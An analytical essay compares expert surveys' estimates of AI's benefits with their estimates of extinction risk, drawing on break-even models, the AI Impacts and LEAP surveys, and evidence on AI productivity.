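On average, researchers in 2023 thought an extremely good outcome was about two and a half times as likely as an extremely bad one. The mean probability for extremely good outcomes was more than twice the median because a minority of researchers gave them very high probabilities. Between 2016 and 2023, the median for extremely good outcomes halved, while the median for extremely bad ones stayed the same.

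Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which analyses the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Of those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

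Reports of survey results often give less attention to good outcomes than to bad ones. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013, and its abstract gives a combined probability for bad and extremely bad outcomes but none for good ones. Portfolio's article on the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey covers extinction, deepfakes and inequality, but has no figure for extremely good outcomes. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers. It gives separate figures for those who expected an extremely negative effect on humanity (9.7%) and a somewhat negative one (19.4%), but a single figure for those who expected a very good or fairly good effect (48.5%).

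The "extremely good" figure is hard to rely on because the only example the question in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives researchers is "rapid growth in human flourishing". One researcher might have 10% growth in mind, and another infinite wealth combined with halved mortality. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, the first outcome would justify an extinction risk of 4.9% and the second 30.4%. The example for "extremely bad" is human extinction, which leaves much less room for interpretation.

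### One disaster and many improvements

Extinction either happens or doesn't, and the break-even rule gives it a value of zero whatever the world was like before. Benefits vary in kind and size, and LEAP used separate questions about infectious diseases, life expectancy, economic growth, the value people place on using AI, and life satisfaction.

The answers imply very different total benefits. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050. But most groups of forecasters expect average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progresses. If a score of zero were as bad as death and welfare rose in proportion to the score, an increase to 5.6 would justify an extinction risk of up to 2.9%. Adding ten years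 to a life expectancy of 85 would justify a risk of up to 10.5%, without discounting.

Each benefit also needs its own baseline. The median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to increase by 16 years by 2100, but six of those years would come even with slow AI progress, so rapid progress accounts for only ten. Slow progress would also reduce deaths from the three infectious diseases to 1.65 million.

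Risk estimates also need a baseline, unless the outcome rarely happens for other reasons. With rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a catastrophe from any cause a 15% chance by 2100, of which the AI-related part is 10%. Attributing the whole 15% to AI would be the same mistake as attributing all 16 years of longer life to it.

These difficulties explain why total benefits are hard to calculate, but not why surveys ask about good outcomes so vaguely. Risks vary too, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides them into 24 areas. Survey designers can avoid adding these up by asking about one severe outcome, whatever its cause. They could do the same for benefits by asking, for example, how likely AI is to double healthy life expectancy by 2070.

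### What laws and funders ask for

The law gives developers a reason to study risks. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a 2025 California law makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires them to estimate their models' benefits. Companies have also adopted safety frameworks that commit them to regular reports. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists two such Risk Reports that Anthropic published in 2026. Anthropic has no comparable series of benefit reports.

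A drug company has to show the FDA that a drug helps patients and that its side effects are acceptable, so it pays for trials that measure the benefit. AI laws leave customers to judge the benefit. This is reasonable for ordinary products, because customers can stop paying for a chatbot that doesn't help them. But people who never use AI would also die in an extinction, and sales don't show whether the benefits are worth that risk to them.

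Funders occasionally ask about benefits. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, commissioned *AI for Health* from Rethink Priorities, whose researchers spent October and November 2025 looking for promising uses of AI in health. They relied on published research and interviews with three experts. They wanted to find good places to donate, which doesn't require estimating AI's total benefit to health.

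Legal requirements explain why companies write more about risks than benefits, but not why there are estimates of the probability of extinction. Neither law requires such an estimate, and system cards rarely contain one. Most come from independent surveys and from individuals who volunteer their opinions.

### What companies gain from large promises

Companies have an incentive to make large, vague promises about benefits. A company that promises to cure cancer can attract investors and employees today, and loses little if the cure is late. A specific promise, such as that one drug will prevent a fifth of deaths from one cancer by 2032, attracts less attention, and everyone can see if the company fails to keep it.

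An OpenAI study partly fits this pattern. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the 250 respondents were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the result doesn't show that AI has made research faster.

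Estimates of AI's benefits can be badly wrong. In 2025, the research organization METR randomly decided for each of 246 programming tasks whether experienced developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, but afterwards believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Newer tools may well help more, but showing that would require another measurement.

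The rest of the OpenAI study is more careful than its headline figure. Liao and colleagues analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. They warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain slow. Companies can therefore publish checkable findings about benefits, although the headline figure was the least checkable finding in this study.

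Companies have an incentive to avoid claims that others could check, but it is hard to prove that they do so deliberately. Commercial interests could distort statements about risk too, since a warning that a product might end the world also advertises its power. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary.

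### Why researchers may not look for a total

Safety researchers may see no need to estimate benefits that they expect to arrive once AI is safe. This is plausible because many surveyed researchers who expect good outcomes also take extinction seriously. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey want more safety research, but only 34% would feel most optimistic about slower AI development, the same share as for faster development. Most of them evidently want a safer route to the benefits rather than no AI. None of these questions asked why people don't study benefits, so this explanation is a guess.

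Bostrom's timing model gives some support to researchers who skip the benefit estimate. If people would live for many centuries after AI is launched, the exact length of their lives hardly affects the best launch date. It matters much more if AI adds only a few decades, so researchers can skip the estimate only if they already know that the benefit is enormous.

A related view is that the risk is too high whatever the benefits. A comment on Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because society should try to make either figure far smaller. That reasoning is sensible for deciding how much to spend on safety, but it doesn't work for deciding whether to use AI, because many break-even risks lie between the two figures. In Jones's model with γ = 2, infinite wealth justifies a 2% risk, but it doesn't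 justify a 17% risk unless AI also lengthens lives.

Economists have a different reason for neglecting the total benefit. Most of their evidence comes from ordinary economies, and many consider explosive growth or an end to ageing too speculative to model. Anthropic's economics team left possible catastrophes out of its growth scenarios. Excluding extreme outcomes makes each forecast easier to defend, but those outcomes affect the break-even risk most.

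Many economists do, however, answer when asked about extreme scenarios. Those whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave growth forecasts even for the rapid-progress scenario. The median LEAP expert, who may not be an economist, sees a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies will be at least 10% in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Forecasters who doubt an extreme benefit can thus assign it a low probability instead of leaving it out.

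### How weak the extinction probabilities are

Many extinction probabilities are not based on a model. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". But he also says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance above 10% over the same period. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's prospects to a coin toss.

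Averaging many such opinions doesn't produce a measurement. Hanania notes that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A typical expert's answer can also become a number that others repeat. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the survey's question to 241 language models. He thinks their answers probably repeat published polls, so their agreement with the human median doesn't independently confirm it.

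The survey has known weaknesses. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. Its authors think it includes too few people from the leading AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such samples may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that asking about extinction itself promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings.

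Wording clearly matters for at least one of the survey's other questions. In the latest edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

More structured studies also disagree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm over the next five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. If the 18 dangers were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 85% or more. LEAP's experts considered a lower bar, an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and gave it at most a 25% probability by 2031. The 18 areas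 overlap, and some, such as inequality, may not produce a single event, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

There is much better evidence for AI's narrow benefits than for its transformative benefits or for any probability of extinction. In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals writing tasks and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher. Randomized drug trials, such as the one for rentosertib, also compare people who get the drug with similar people who don't.

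A precise trial result doesn't make broader estimates based on it precise. Estimating how much faster writing will add to economic growth requires assumptions about how much work consists of writing and what people do with the time they save. Estimating how much longer people will live, based on one better lung drug, requires an assumption about how many other diseases AI will help with. Each assumption adds uncertainty, and the final estimate can be as uncertain as an estimate of extinction risk.

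### What a good estimate of the total benefit would need

A rigorous benefit estimate would have to start with an outcome that people can recognize, such as a worldwide life expectancy of 100 by 2070, and compare it with the same year in a world without the dangerous AI. It would give probabilities for several sizes of benefit, including none, and separate uncertainty about whether powerful AI will exist from uncertainty about what it could do. Global averages would also have to account for people the benefits don't reach. Comparing the total with extinction would require an explicit method for converting health and income into one unit.

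Some results should be checkable within a few years. LEAP already asks experts what share of 2040 sales of newly approved American drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of experts forecast 50% and the bottom quarter 10%. Sales don't measure how many lives a drug saves, but they would show which experts better understood the pace of drug discovery.

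LEAP's question about the monetary value of AI comes closest to a single estimate of AI's total benefit to users. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects American chatbot users in 2030 to require an average of $1,500 a month to give up generative AI. That is $18,000 a year, about a third of average consumption. In Jones's function with γ = 2, a consumption increase of that size would justify an extinction risk of 3.9%. Forecasters think a minority of heavy users raises the average a lot. The figure also leaves out benefits people would still enjoy if they stopped using chatbots, such as new medicines.

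The two LEAP rounds from 2026 are the nearest thing to a forecast of benefits and risks from the same panel under the same scenarios. Suppose rapid AI raises growth from 2% to 5% and lengthens lives by the same proportion as the rise from 85 to 95 years. In Jones's second model with γ = 2, the break-even extinction risk would be 8.4% if both benefits arrived at once, and 2.6% if growth changed only in 2050 and mortality only in 2100. The experts expect gradual change, so the answer probably lies in between.

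Rapid progress raises the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. The additional expected deaths would be 8% of the population if every catastrophe killed everyone, and 0.8% if each killed a tenth of people. This range overlaps almost completely with the break-even risks, so we can't tell from the forecasts whether the expected benefits or harms are larger. The institute could reduce this uncertainty by asking the panel how many people a catastrophe would kill and how soon the benefits would reach most of the world.
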